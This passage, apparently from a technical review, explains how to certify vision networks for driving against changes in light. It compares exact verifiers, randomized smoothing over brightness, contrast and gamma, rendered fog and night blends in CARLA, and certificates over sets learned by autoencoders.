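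Another benchmark uses YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The α,β-CROWN team took YOLOv2, replaced its main part with a much smaller network to simplify verification, and reduced the input to 52 × 52 pixels. An instance counts as proved if, for every allowed change of the picture, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64.

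| Benchmark | Network | What may vary | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Binarized, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | All pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Reduced YOLO | Detector with 52 × 52 input | All pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Challenging certified training | Six classifiers trained to be provable | All pixels | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all | 18 | 18 | 0 |
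| CCTSDB YOLO | Detector, about 100,000 parameters | Two inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 |

The last two rows weaken the argument from scale. VGG16 is a full-size ImageNet classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, although some of them let only a single pixel vary. Four tools solved every CCTSDB instance, each of which has only two unknown inputs. A proof over brightness and contrast also has two unknowns, so it may well be feasible for larger networks than the ones in the previous section, but none of these five benchmarks tests that.

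Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of its six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the runs timed out overall, and 14% did for the worst network. The reduced YOLO detector takes in 8,112 numbers, while a full-HD colour picture holds about 6.2 million. The verifiers in this competition still cannot handle the full detector, whereas a statistical method only has to be able to run it.

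### Smoothing over brightness

Randomized smoothing replaces the single prediction of the original network, called the base classifier, with a vote. The software makes many copies of a picture, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Li and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as returning the most probable label under such random changes, so the result of the vote is an estimate of that label.

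Let the random shift ε follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier outputs "stop" for the picture x + ε, and pB the highest probability of any other class. If the sun comes out and raises every pixel by δ, the software adds its random shifts to the brighter picture, so the base classifier receives x + δ + ε. The possible pictures are still x plus some number t, but t now follows a normal distribution centred on δ instead of 0.

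How far can the probability of "stop" fall? It depends on which values of t make the base classifier answer "stop", and nobody knows that set exactly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, identifies the worst case. For a positive δ, the set that loses the most probability is the one lying as far as possible to the left, which consists of all t below σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift, this set has probability

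Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ).

By the same reasoning, the rival class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + δ/σ). "Stop" is certain to win as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which means

δ < R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) gives this radius for every additive change, meaning one where applying it with two parameters in turn is the same as applying it once with their sum. For σ = 0.3, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.645, so R ≈ 0.15 · 3.29 ≈ 0.49. The certificate covers every brightness shift up to 0.49 in either direction.

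The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows that the formula can be exact. Its margin under a pure brightness shift is 0.3 − b, so it outputs "stop" for every b below 0.3. With σ = 0.3, pA is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and the radius is 0.3·Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 0.3, which is where the label changes. The formula is exact here because the set of "stop" shifts is the worst case of the lemma. For most classifiers, the true limit is larger than the radius the formula gives.

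The derivation does not depend on the network's internal structure, so the network can have any number of layers and any type of neuron, as long as the software can run it.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample. Korzh and colleagues draw 1,000 random settings per picture and count how often the base classifier gives the top label. From that count they calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on pA, which in their experiments has a probability of at most 0.001 of exceeding the true value. They treat all other classes as a single class with probability 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

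For σ = 0.3, their settings give approximately the following results.

| Votes for the top label, out of 1,000 | Lower limit on pA | Certified brightness shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.73 |
| 950 | 0.923 | 0.43 |
| 900 | 0.865 | 0.33 |
| 750 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 553 | just above 0.5 | almost 0 |

With 950 votes, the certified shift is 0.43 rather than 0.49, because the calculation has to allow for the possibility that the sample favored the winning answer by chance. Even a unanimous vote certifies a shift of at most 0.73. Raising that limit to 1.14 requires 100,000 samples.

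Below about 553 votes, the lower limit on pA drops under one half and the sample does not establish a winner. The classifier should then abstain, returning no label. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. In a vehicle, the planner would have to treat the sign as unread, which is safer than using a wrong speed limit but leaves the car without a speed limit.

A system that certifies ten pictures a second produces 36,000 certificates an hour. At an error probability of 0.001 per picture, up to 36 of them, on average, could rest on an overestimated pA, though an overestimate does not always lead to a wrong label. Lowering the error probability to one in a billion makes overestimates much rarer and, with the same 1,000 samples, reduces the best possible certified shift only from 0.73 to 0.61.

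Exact verifiers also make mistakes, though for other reasons. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and gave one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers. In a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at this task, but some of its proofs may also be false. It gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the 200 instances were unlikely to reveal a false proof because the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples. An engineer can calculate the error probability of a vote and make it as small as necessary, but nobody has a comparable figure for undiscovered bugs in a verifier. The software that counts the votes can also have bugs.

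### Noise on one number instead of 150,528

Researchers first used randomized smoothing against pixel-wise changes, adding independent noise to every pixel. The radius formula is the same, but here the radius bounds the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A brightness shift that is small in each pixel is large in this measure. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, so shifting all of them by 0.4 gives a length of 0.4·√150,528 ≈ 155.

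Suppose the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. To certify a length of 155, the noise on each pixel would need a standard deviation of about 67, when pixel values range only from 0 to 1, and no classifier could recognise anything in such a picture. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.5, the certificate would cover brightness shifts of up to 0.003, which is less than one step of an 8-bit camera. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work on this difficulty, where it is called the curse of dimensionality.

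Random brightness shifts avoid the problem because the noise and the change lie along the same line. The shift has length 0.4 on that line however many pixels the picture has.

### Contrast, gamma and combinations

Contrast needs a change of parameter before the formula applies, because successive gains multiply. Normally distributed noise around a gain of 1 would also sometimes make the gain negative, which inverts light and dark in the image. Li and colleagues therefore write the gain as e^k. Two successive changes then have the combined gain e^(k₁ + k₂), so k is additive and the radius applies to k. If k is normally distributed, the gain is log-normal and always positive.

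The certified range then becomes lopsided, and a decrease in contrast is harder to certify than an increase of the same percentage. A gain of 1.4 means k = 0.34, while a gain of 0.6 means k = −0.51. With σ = 0.3, certifying the upper limit requires pA above 0.87, and certifying the lower limit requires pA above 0.96.

Gamma works similarly, since (x^γ₁)^γ₂ = x^(γ₁·γ₂) and the exponents multiply. Korzh and colleagues draw them from a Rayleigh distribution, which also produces only positive numbers. The best choice of noise depends on the change, and knowing that a parameter can move in only one direction allows a larger guarantee. For Gaussian blur, whose strength can never be negative, Li and colleagues found that exponentially distributed noise certifies more than normal noise.

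Brightness and contrast together take more work. With the formula of Li and colleagues, x' = e^k·(x + b), two changes in a row give

e^(k₁ + k₂)·(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂).

The result is again a single change of the same kind, so these researchers call the changes resolvable. But the second shift is multiplied by e^(−k₁), so the parameters do not simply add. If haze reduces the gain to 0.6, each random shift acts as if it were 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times larger, and some of the copies will be more extreme than any in the original vote.

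Li and colleagues first calculate how much of the majority could survive this stronger noise, and then apply a radius to what is left. Take σ = 0.6 for both k and b, and pA = 0.99. At a gain of 0.6, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.99 to 0.88. Treating all rival classes as one, the condition for a certificate is

√((k/0.6)² + (b/1.0)²) < Φ⁻¹(0.88) ≈ 1.16,

where 1.0 is the noise of 0.6 divided by the gain. With k = −0.51 and b = 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.94, so the certificate holds at this setting. With pA = 0.95 it would fail.

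### Three methods on photographs

Li and colleagues presented their method at a computer security conference in 2021. It was an important step because, by their account, earlier methods had certified almost nothing on ImageNet against such changes. However, it needs a separate calculation for each type of change, a limitation that the two later methods are meant to remove.

Hao and colleagues address changes such as zoom blur, where two changes in a row do not combine into one change of the same type. They train a second network to imitate the change. This network encodes the picture and the strength of the change separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum back into a picture. Because the codes add, a version of the radius formula applies. The method needs extra noise, as large as the picture itself, inside the imitating network. The certificate also depends on how well the imitation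 matches the real change. They derive a bound on the imitation error and consider this error negligible in practice.

Korzh and colleagues keep the real formula and compute the certificate numerically. They bound how fast the probability of the top label can change as the setting moves, whatever the base classifier is. For each of many settings, the program searches for the worst classifier consistent with the observed probability. It then adds up the worst rates of change along a path from the original picture to the altered one. If the total is too small to bring the probability down to one half, the certificate holds for the whole path. For a brightness shift with normal noise, this gives σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) again. The program has to compute the curves of worst rates only once for each type of change.

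The curves are estimated from finite samples, so they have their own error. The stated error probability of 0.001 covers only the count of votes. Korzh and colleagues estimate the curves' error separately and report that larger samples barely change the curves, but a strict certificate would have to include this error.

They also compared the three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

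| Change | Range | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast | gain 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% |
| Gamma | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | – |
| Gamma | 1 to 2 | 66% | – | – |
| Brightness and contrast | the two ranges above | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4 and 0.6 to 2 | 62% | – | – |
| Brightness and sideways or vertical movement | −0.2 to 0.2 and up to 56 pixels | 46% | 2% | – |

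The percentages are certified accuracy. A dash means the comparison has no certificate for that method. With 500 photographs, the sampling error of each figure is about two percentage points, so the three methods perform about equally well for light alone. The method of Korzh and colleagues has a clearer advantage for gamma, where an earlier smoothing method by Muravev and Petiushko reached 61% and 54% over the two ranges.

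These results are strong for such wide ranges. In the experiment that opened this subject, random brightness changes of the same size reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to 21.8%. Part of the gain comes from training. Korzh and colleagues first trained the base classifier further on altered pictures, which took 3 to 18 hours on one graphics processor. When they combined brightness, contrast and movement, certified accuracy fell to 6%, even with narrower ranges. They attribute such results to too much smoothing, which often left the correct label with less than half of the votes.

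On CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, all three methods certify between 83% and 87% of images against changes in brightness, and against combined changes in brightness and contrast. The comparison covers only classifiers and does not include traffic signs. Korzh and colleagues leave object detection to future work.

### A statistical guarantee for the unchanged network

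Some verification tools have since begun to offer a different kind of statistical guarantee. Ladner and colleagues describe two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and the newer n2v, that offer conformal inference alongside exact proofs. According to the NNV team, conformal inference scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The team cites 2025 work that applies it to networks that classify every pixel of an image.

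For the simplest statistical certificate, a tester draws 999 light settings at random, runs the network on the picture altered by each one, and records the lowest margin. If another setting is drawn from the same distribution, the chance that its margin is lower is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 draws is equally likely to have the lowest margin. This holds for any network and doesn't require changing it.

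But the guarantee holds only for typical settings. If the label flips at one setting in 10,000, then 999 random draws will miss it about nine times out of ten. A smoothing certificate covers every setting within its radius, and only the estimate of pA depends on chance. For ordinary changes of daylight, a guarantee about typical settings may be good enough if the random draws resemble the light on the road. It offers little protection against someone who searches for a setting that flips the label.

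### A classifier that has to vote

The most common objection to smoothing is that it certifies the vote rather than the base classifier, which may well fail at some brightness within the certified range. Pei and colleagues found such scattered failures in all kinds of image classifiers, and a deterministic proof is impossible for a range that contains one. In the vote, correct answers outweigh isolated failures, so smoothing corrects the classifier and certifies the corrected version. The objection therefore matters only if the vehicle keeps using the base classifier, and a manufacturer that wants to rely on the certificate has to install the vote.

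Computing time therefore matters. Korzh and colleagues needed 1,350 seconds to certify 500 photographs against brightness and contrast, plus 170 seconds once to build the curves. The method of Li and colleagues took 1,675 seconds. At 2.7 seconds per picture, a car at 50 km/h travels about 37 metres before the certificate is ready. Faster chips and smaller networks would help, and a traffic sign classifier is usually much smaller than ResNet-50. Still, at 30 pictures a second, 1,000 votes per picture require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

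One answer is to certify only test pictures during development and to use fewer votes on the road. If the correct label has a probability of 0.95, eleven votes return the wrong label only about six times in a million. However, the light may already have changed when the camera takes the picture. Halfway to the certified limit of 0.49, the guaranteed probability is 0.79, and eleven votes could be wrong in 1.3% of cases. With 101 votes, this risk is negligible again. Close to the limit, the guaranteed probability approaches one half, and no practical number of votes is enough. A manufacturer could certify a wider range than the vehicle needs, so that it never has to operate near the limit.

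For brightness shifts alone, between −0.4 and 0.4, the exhaustive check of Pei and colleagues takes 205 runs, while smoothing takes 1,000. Smoothing becomes attractive when changes combine, because checking every pair of their brightness shifts and contrast gains takes up to 6.5 million runs, while smoothing still takes 1,000. Smoothing may also return a certified label in cases where the exhaustive check finds a failure and can only report it.

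### Clipping and the composition rule

The derivation of the radius relies on the composition rule that a shift by δ followed by a shift by ε equals one shift by δ + ε. Clipping breaks this rule. A pixel at 0.9 raised by 0.3 stops at 1, and a further shift of −0.3 takes it to 0.7, not back to 0.9. The formula of Li and colleagues has no clipping step, and their definition of a resolvable change excludes clipping.

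A two-pixel example shows how clipping can invalidate a certificate. Let x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, and let the base classifier answer "stop" whenever x₁ − x₂ − 0.55 is positive. A brightness shift without clipping doesn't change the difference between the pixels, so the margin is 0.05 for every random shift and every vote is for "stop". With σ = 0.3 and 1,000 samples, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.73. If the scene then gets brighter by 0.2, the camera records 1 and 0.5, because pixel values cannot exceed 1. The margin becomes −0.05, and every vote goes to the other class. The certificate is still correct for the unclipped shifts in the formula, but it doesn't account for clipping in the camera.

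The certificate is valid as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1. For a picture with values between 0.14 and 0.94, this allows shifts from −0.14 to 0.06, a much smaller range than the ±0.4 in the ImageNet experiments. Photographs often contain some black or white pixels, and then the certificate strictly covers no shift at all. A few clipped pixels will rarely change a label, but the proof does not establish this.

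Clipping the random copies as well helps a little. In the example, the share of votes for "stop" falls from 100% to 57%, and with 1,000 samples the certified shift falls to about 0.01. No pixel clips within that range, so the certificate is valid. But in general, the camera image may have lost information before the vote, and the software cannot then restore the composition rule.

Li and colleagues describe a more general method in the same paper, although they developed it for rotation. It applies to any change that alters pixel values continuously, including brightness with clipping. They test a grid of settings, adding independent noise to every pixel at each one. If the grid is fine enough, each setting in between produces a picture so close to a tested one that the ordinary pixel-wise radius covers the difference.

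Larger pictures require more runs of the network. If the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the guaranteed probability is 0.9 at every grid point, the radius is 0.64 in Euclidean length. Clipping never moves two shifted pictures further apart, so two settings that differ by s produce pictures at most s·√n apart, where n is the number of pixel values. For a 32 × 32 colour picture of a traffic sign, 35 grid points cover the range from −0.4 to 0.4, which means 35,000 runs at 1,000 samples per point. An ImageNet picture needs about 243 grid points and 243,000 runs, or roughly 11 minutes at the speed Korzh and colleagues measured. The classifier must also read signs through heavy pixel noise, which will probably reduce its accuracy.

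Rounding to 8 bits also breaks the composition rule, but by much less. Korzh and colleagues note that Muravev and Petiushko account for the conversion to 8-bit colour in their work on contrast and gamma.

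## Certificates over rendered or learned lighting conditions

All the certificates described so far start from a formula for light, such as a·x + b for brightness and contrast or x^γ for gamma. Nightfall doesn't fit such a formula. Two patches of road might both have the pixel value 0.4 in daylight, but after dark the one in the headlight beam rises to 0.6 and the one outside it drops to 0.1. A single gain, shift or gamma curve always maps equal pixels to equal values, so no setting produces the night image, however wide the certified range. A smooth bias field couldn't reproduce the sharp edge of the beam either.

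In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) argue that the perturbation set, rather than the solver, is now the main limit on certification for automated driving. A pixel-wise ball large enough to cover night scenes also contains images that no camera could produce, so they build their sets from images of the lighting condition instead.

### A dial between two pictures

The images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It can render the same stretch of road twice from exactly the same camera position, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. Ghalan and colleagues blend the two pictures with a single number s:

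x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_cond − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

The picture is the clear one at s = 0 and shows the full condition at s = 1. At s = 0.5, the patch in the headlight beam has the value 0.5 and the patch outside it has 0.25. Once the two pictures are fixed, the formula is linear in s, so it fits into an extra first layer with s as its only input. The result needs no clipping, because a blend of two values between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1.

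Each network in this study takes a cropped, shrunken camera picture and returns a steering angle, not a class label. A simple controller holds the simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 mph (about 9 metres per second). For each of two roads, a highway and an arterial road with tighter bends, the researchers trained one network on clear weather alone and one on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. They learned to imitate larger networks, which the researchers did not try to verify.

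At regular positions along the road, the verifier bounds how much the steering on x(s) can differ from the steering on the clear picture. It uses CROWN, a linear-bound method, and divides the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the allowed limit. Dividing the range more finely helped much more than using a more elaborate version of the algorithm, which ran far longer for almost no gain.

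### Where the limit of 0.0120 comes from

A steering angle can be slightly off without harm, so the proof needs a tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues derive it from the lane width. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, mirrors included, which leaves a centred car (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side.

Suppose a steering error of Δδ radians lasts for T seconds, at speed v and with a distance L between the axles. For small angles, the error changes the car's turning rate by v·Δδ/L radians per second. After t seconds, the heading is therefore off by v·Δδ·t/L. The car drifts sideways at v times this heading error, and adding up the drift over T seconds gives the distance

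y = v²·T²·Δδ / (2L).

With y = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the largest tolerable error is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so this error is 0.84/70 = 0.0120 in their units.

T, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane, is the weakest of these numbers. The researchers fitted it to the highway drives and reused it on the arterial road. The formula squares T, so setting it to 1.5 s, roughly the time human drivers need to react to a surprise, would raise the tolerance from 0.012 to about 0.018. According to the paper, all the highway verdicts would stay the same. Some of the arterial verdicts are less secure.

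The limit applies to the average deviation over the whole lap, because a short spike that soon reverses barely affects the car's path. When the researchers tested the worst single frame instead, they rejected networks that drove cleanly. Each position may have its own strength s, so the set includes fog that thickens and thins from one position to the next. Ten strengths at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving.

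The calculation behind that number is simpler than it sounds. The average deviation is largest when the deviation at every position is largest, so the verifier can check each position separately. For the arterial road, that means checking 133 × 16 = 2,128 pieces, which takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Certified and driven outcomes

The researchers also drove each network for three laps in each condition. A network failed if the car left its lane at any point.

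| Road | Trained on | Condition | Drive | Largest distance from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | passed | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | failed | over 0.67 m | refused |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | failed | over 0.67 m | refused |
| Highway | Four conditions | Fog | passed | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | Four conditions | Night | passed | 0.26 m | certified |
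| Highway | Four conditions | Low sun | passed | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | failed | over 0.67 m | refused |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | failed | over 0.67 m | refused |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | failed | over 0.67 m | refused |
| Arterial | Four conditions | Fog | passed | 0.59 m | refused |
| Arterial | Four conditions | Night | passed | 0.30 m | refused |
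| Arterial | Four conditions | Low sun | passed | 0.67 m | certified |

The table leaves out clear weather. All four networks passed there, but their certificates are empty, since the clear picture cannot deviate from itself.

The verdicts match the drives in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. Both mismatches involve the arterial network trained on four conditions, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. The verifier could not certify these cases because a certificate must cover more conditions than the car met. Fog is uniform over a lap, and no single strength pushed the average steering deviation past the tolerance. But the certificate must also cover patterns in which the strength varies by position so that all the deviations are in the same direction. The researchers found such patterns, with average deviations of 1.18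 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound verifier could have certified these cases, however tight its bounds.

It is unclear whether such a pattern matters on a road. Fog can be patchy, and street lamps make the light vary every few metres, but neither varies to match a particular network's weaknesses. Limiting how much s may change between neighbouring positions would probably give a more realistic set, but it would also make the calculation harder, because the verifier could no longer treat each position separately. The refusals also depend on T, and at 1.5 s neither pattern would break the limit.

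### Fog at strength 0.41

On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog. Its computed average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance at full fog, but peaked at 1.01 at strength s = 0.41. Under low sun, the deviation was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. Checking only the two rendered conditions would have certified both cases, even though the car left its lane in both.

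Ghalan and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure lay between the test cases. A sceptic might answer that this doesn't follow, because the car drove in full fog and never received an image with s = 0.41. With a deviation of 0.69, it should have stayed in its lane, but it didn't. The limit therefore failed to predict what happened at the fog strength the researchers tested, and the verifier refused the certificate for a different reason. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate fog strengths, which the paper leaves to future work.

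The averaging may explain the discrepancy. The 133 positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so the average covers about three and a half minutes, while the tolerance comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. If the steering is off by five times the tolerance for ten positions in a row and perfect everywhere else, the average is 50/133, or 0.38 of the tolerance, and the case passes. But by the paper's own formula, a car with that error reaches the edge of its lane in less than a second. An average over a few seconds would be closer to the derivation. Another possible cause is that a drifting car's camera records the road from positions where nobody captured a picture.

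The fog result is also very close to the limit. With T = 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s, a deviation of 1.01 would count as acceptable. But the low-sun result would still break the limit at T = 1.5 s.

A certificate in this study also compares the network's steering with its own steering in clear weather, not with correct steering. In clear weather, the arterial network trained on four conditions already strays up to 0.40 m from the centre of the lane. Under low sun, it got a certificate and passed its laps, but it used all of the available 0.67 m.

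The researchers looked for the cause of the large difference in results between the two roads and ruled out network size and image resolution. They also trained sixteen more copies of the four-condition network for the arterial road, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. The remaining explanation is the road itself, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. A certificate for fog on one road is therefore not evidence about fog on the other.

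### From steering to traffic signs

The blend works unchanged for a sign classifier. The verifier then bounds the margin instead of the steering angle and uses neither the tolerance nor the fitted value of T.

Averaging across frames doesn't transfer to sign recognition, because a steering error in one frame can cancel out in the next, but by then the planner may already have acted on a wrong speed limit. The nearest equivalent would be a vote over all the frames in which the same sign appears. GTSRB photographs also have no matching versions taken from the same spot in fog, so an engineer would have to render the signs as well.

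### A formula that looks like fog

Before turning to rendered endpoints, Ghalan and colleagues tried a formula. The Koschmieder model treats fog as a mixture of the light from an object and the light that the fog itself scatters towards the camera. For an object at distance d, the pixel becomes

x' = t·x + (1 − t)·A, with t = e^(−β·d),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. The model reproduced CARLA's fog pictures respectably, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area (1 would be a perfect match). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

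This is probably the study's most useful negative result. A proof about a network needs images that affect the network as the real lighting condition would, and pixel similarity doesn't guarantee that. For example, a faint pattern in the road surface may change the steering even if it hardly changes R².

CARLA runs on a game engine, though, and its fog is also a model. The experiment shows that the two models of fog differ, but not that the formula is further from real fog than CARLA is.

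Real photographs would provide stronger evidence than rendered images, but suitable pairs are rare. The researchers considered a public dataset that matches each bad-weather picture with a clear one of the same place. The pictures in each pair come from separate drives, so the camera position and traffic differ as well as the weather. The researchers also dropped rain, because the CARLA simulator renders it with a random element that two fixed pictures cannot represent.

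### Blends that no weather produces

A blend of two images can be unrealistic even when both endpoints are rendered, and the fog formula can show how far it is from real thinner fog. A dense fog with β = 0.05 per metre makes up 39% of a pixel's value at a distance of 10 m and 99% at 100 m. A blend with s = 0.41 reduces these shares to 16% and 41%. A real fog that contributes 16% at 10 m contributes 83% at 100 m, twice as much as in the blend. The blend therefore shows the distant road much more clearly than any real fog that looks the same close to the car.

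The gap is smaller for a network whose input covers only the nearest part of the road. If the blend and the thinner fog match at 5 m, their shares at 20 m are 26% and 32%.

Finished pictures have gone through a gamma curve, so their pixel values are not proportional to light. If they were, a blend of day and night pictures would show a weaker sun together with dimmed headlights, because light adds up. Even that would be unrealistic, since cars don't brighten their headlights gradually as the sun goes down. Shadows are a bigger problem because they move. If a lamp post's shadow falls in different places in two pictures, a blend of them contains two faint shadows instead of one dark one. The arterial low-sun condition avoids most of this problem because the whole road lay in shadow.

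Because of these errors, a failure at an impossible blend may be a false alarm, and a certificate over the blends may not cover the dusk that the car drives through. The failure in fog at s = 0.41 may be such a false alarm.

With a simulator, an engineer can check the blends fairly easily by rendering fog at several intermediate densities and comparing the network's output on each render with its output on the closest blend. If the outputs differ too much, the engineer can build the set from short straight steps through the intermediate renders instead of one straight line from clear to dense fog. Adding a small allowance on every pixel could cover the remaining gap, but it would loosen the bounds somewhat.

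### Learning the set from examples

Where neither a formula nor a pair of renders is good enough, a second network, usually a variational autoencoder, can learn the condition from examples. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. Training pushes similar pictures towards nearby codes, so a small region of codes represents a family of pictures. The verifier then treats the decoder and the driving network as a single network that takes the code as input.

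Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) describe a verification method called SEVIN in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They recorded camera pictures and steering angles on a single-lane track in CARLA, reduced each picture to 80 × 64 grey pixels, and used an autoencoder to compress these 5,120 numbers into eight. They grouped the resulting codes by steering angle and enclosed each group in a convex region, a shape without dents or holes. One property requires that every code in the region for positive steering angles leads to a positive angle. Another requires that every code in the region for angles between 0.1 and 0.4 leads to an angle in that range.

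To include changes in light, they retrained the autoencoder on the original pictures and copies with randomly altered brightness. They tested two steering networks, the small NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, against five properties.

| Brightness of the training pictures | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80–120% of the original | 4 of 5 hold | 5 of 5 hold |
| 60–140% | 4 of 5 hold | 5 of 5 hold |
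| 50–150% | not tested | 3 of 5 hold |

Each proof took less than a second. Working directly on the pixels, the same verifier needed three to five seconds for comparable properties.

SEVIN's properties are more ambitious than local robustness because they cover a whole class of scenes, including scenes nobody recorded, and not just altered versions of one picture. But the percentages are easy to misread, because they describe the pictures used to train the autoencoder. A particular camera picture at 83% brightness belongs to the certified set only if some code in the region decodes to it, and decoders usually lose detail. To apply the certificate to camera pictures, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a picture with its reconstruction changes the steering only slightly, ideally by about 1%. They compare the network's output instead of the pixels, a choice that the failure of the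 fog formula supports. But one can measure this change only on available pictures, so it remains an assumption for all the others.

Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition includes a similar combination of an image generator and a controller, for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The two form one network with four inputs. Two inputs give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings.

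### One picture and its learned variants

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, stay closer to local robustness. Their generator G receives the original picture x as well as a code z. The perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and the spread that the encoder has learned for this picture. A larger δ allows stronger changes.

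Generators of this kind usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. A verifier encloses the S between two straight lines, and the resulting errors add up over the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph. Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where it produces a false counterexample, a point that lies between the lines but not on the S. They add a bent line that excludes this point, then run the verifier again. For fog on small photographs, this modestly raised the largest provable δ, from 0.273 to 0.287, in one pairing of generator and classifier.

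They then tested the first 100 correctly classified pictures for each change, with up to 20 minutes per picture. The table gives the number certified.

| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
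| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An engineer can't read these numbers as a range of lighting conditions. The same δ means a different amount of change for each generator and, because σ(x) scales it, for each picture. The fog column drops steeply, perhaps only because δ = 0.5 stands for a larger change in fog than in brightness.

The researchers produced their training examples with software that adds brightness, contrast and fog to clean pictures, although the title calls the shifts "real-world". For brightness and contrast, the generator therefore learns to approximate a function that two ReLU neurons per pixel can compute exactly, and the exact formula is the better choice. Fog suits the method better, although here the generator learns to imitate artificial fog.

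### When the generator leaves something out

A proof of this kind holds only for the pictures that the generator can produce. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, explain how this limit can create false assurance. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a family that includes autoencoders.) If the decoder fails to reproduce a certain variation, the verifier may still prove that the network is stable under it. For example, if a decoder drew every dusk scene at medium brightness, a certificate for dusk would be easy to obtain but would not cover any dark pictures.

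They remedy this by removing the decoder from the proof. They split the network under test in two and attach an invertible encoder, one that can run backwards without loss, to the features that the first half computes. The verifier starts from a region of codes, runs the encoder backwards to get the matching features, and passes these through the second half of the network. The decoder only turns a counterexample into a picture that a person can inspect.

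The proofs also become much easier. On a face classifier, the older arrangement with a large decoder proved none of 100 properties and left 58 undecided, while the new arrangement proved between 88 and 99. For a ResNet18 that classifies traffic signs, the new arrangement proved 96 of 100 properties, in about two seconds each. The traffic-sign properties covered changes in the sign's position and angle, not changes of light.

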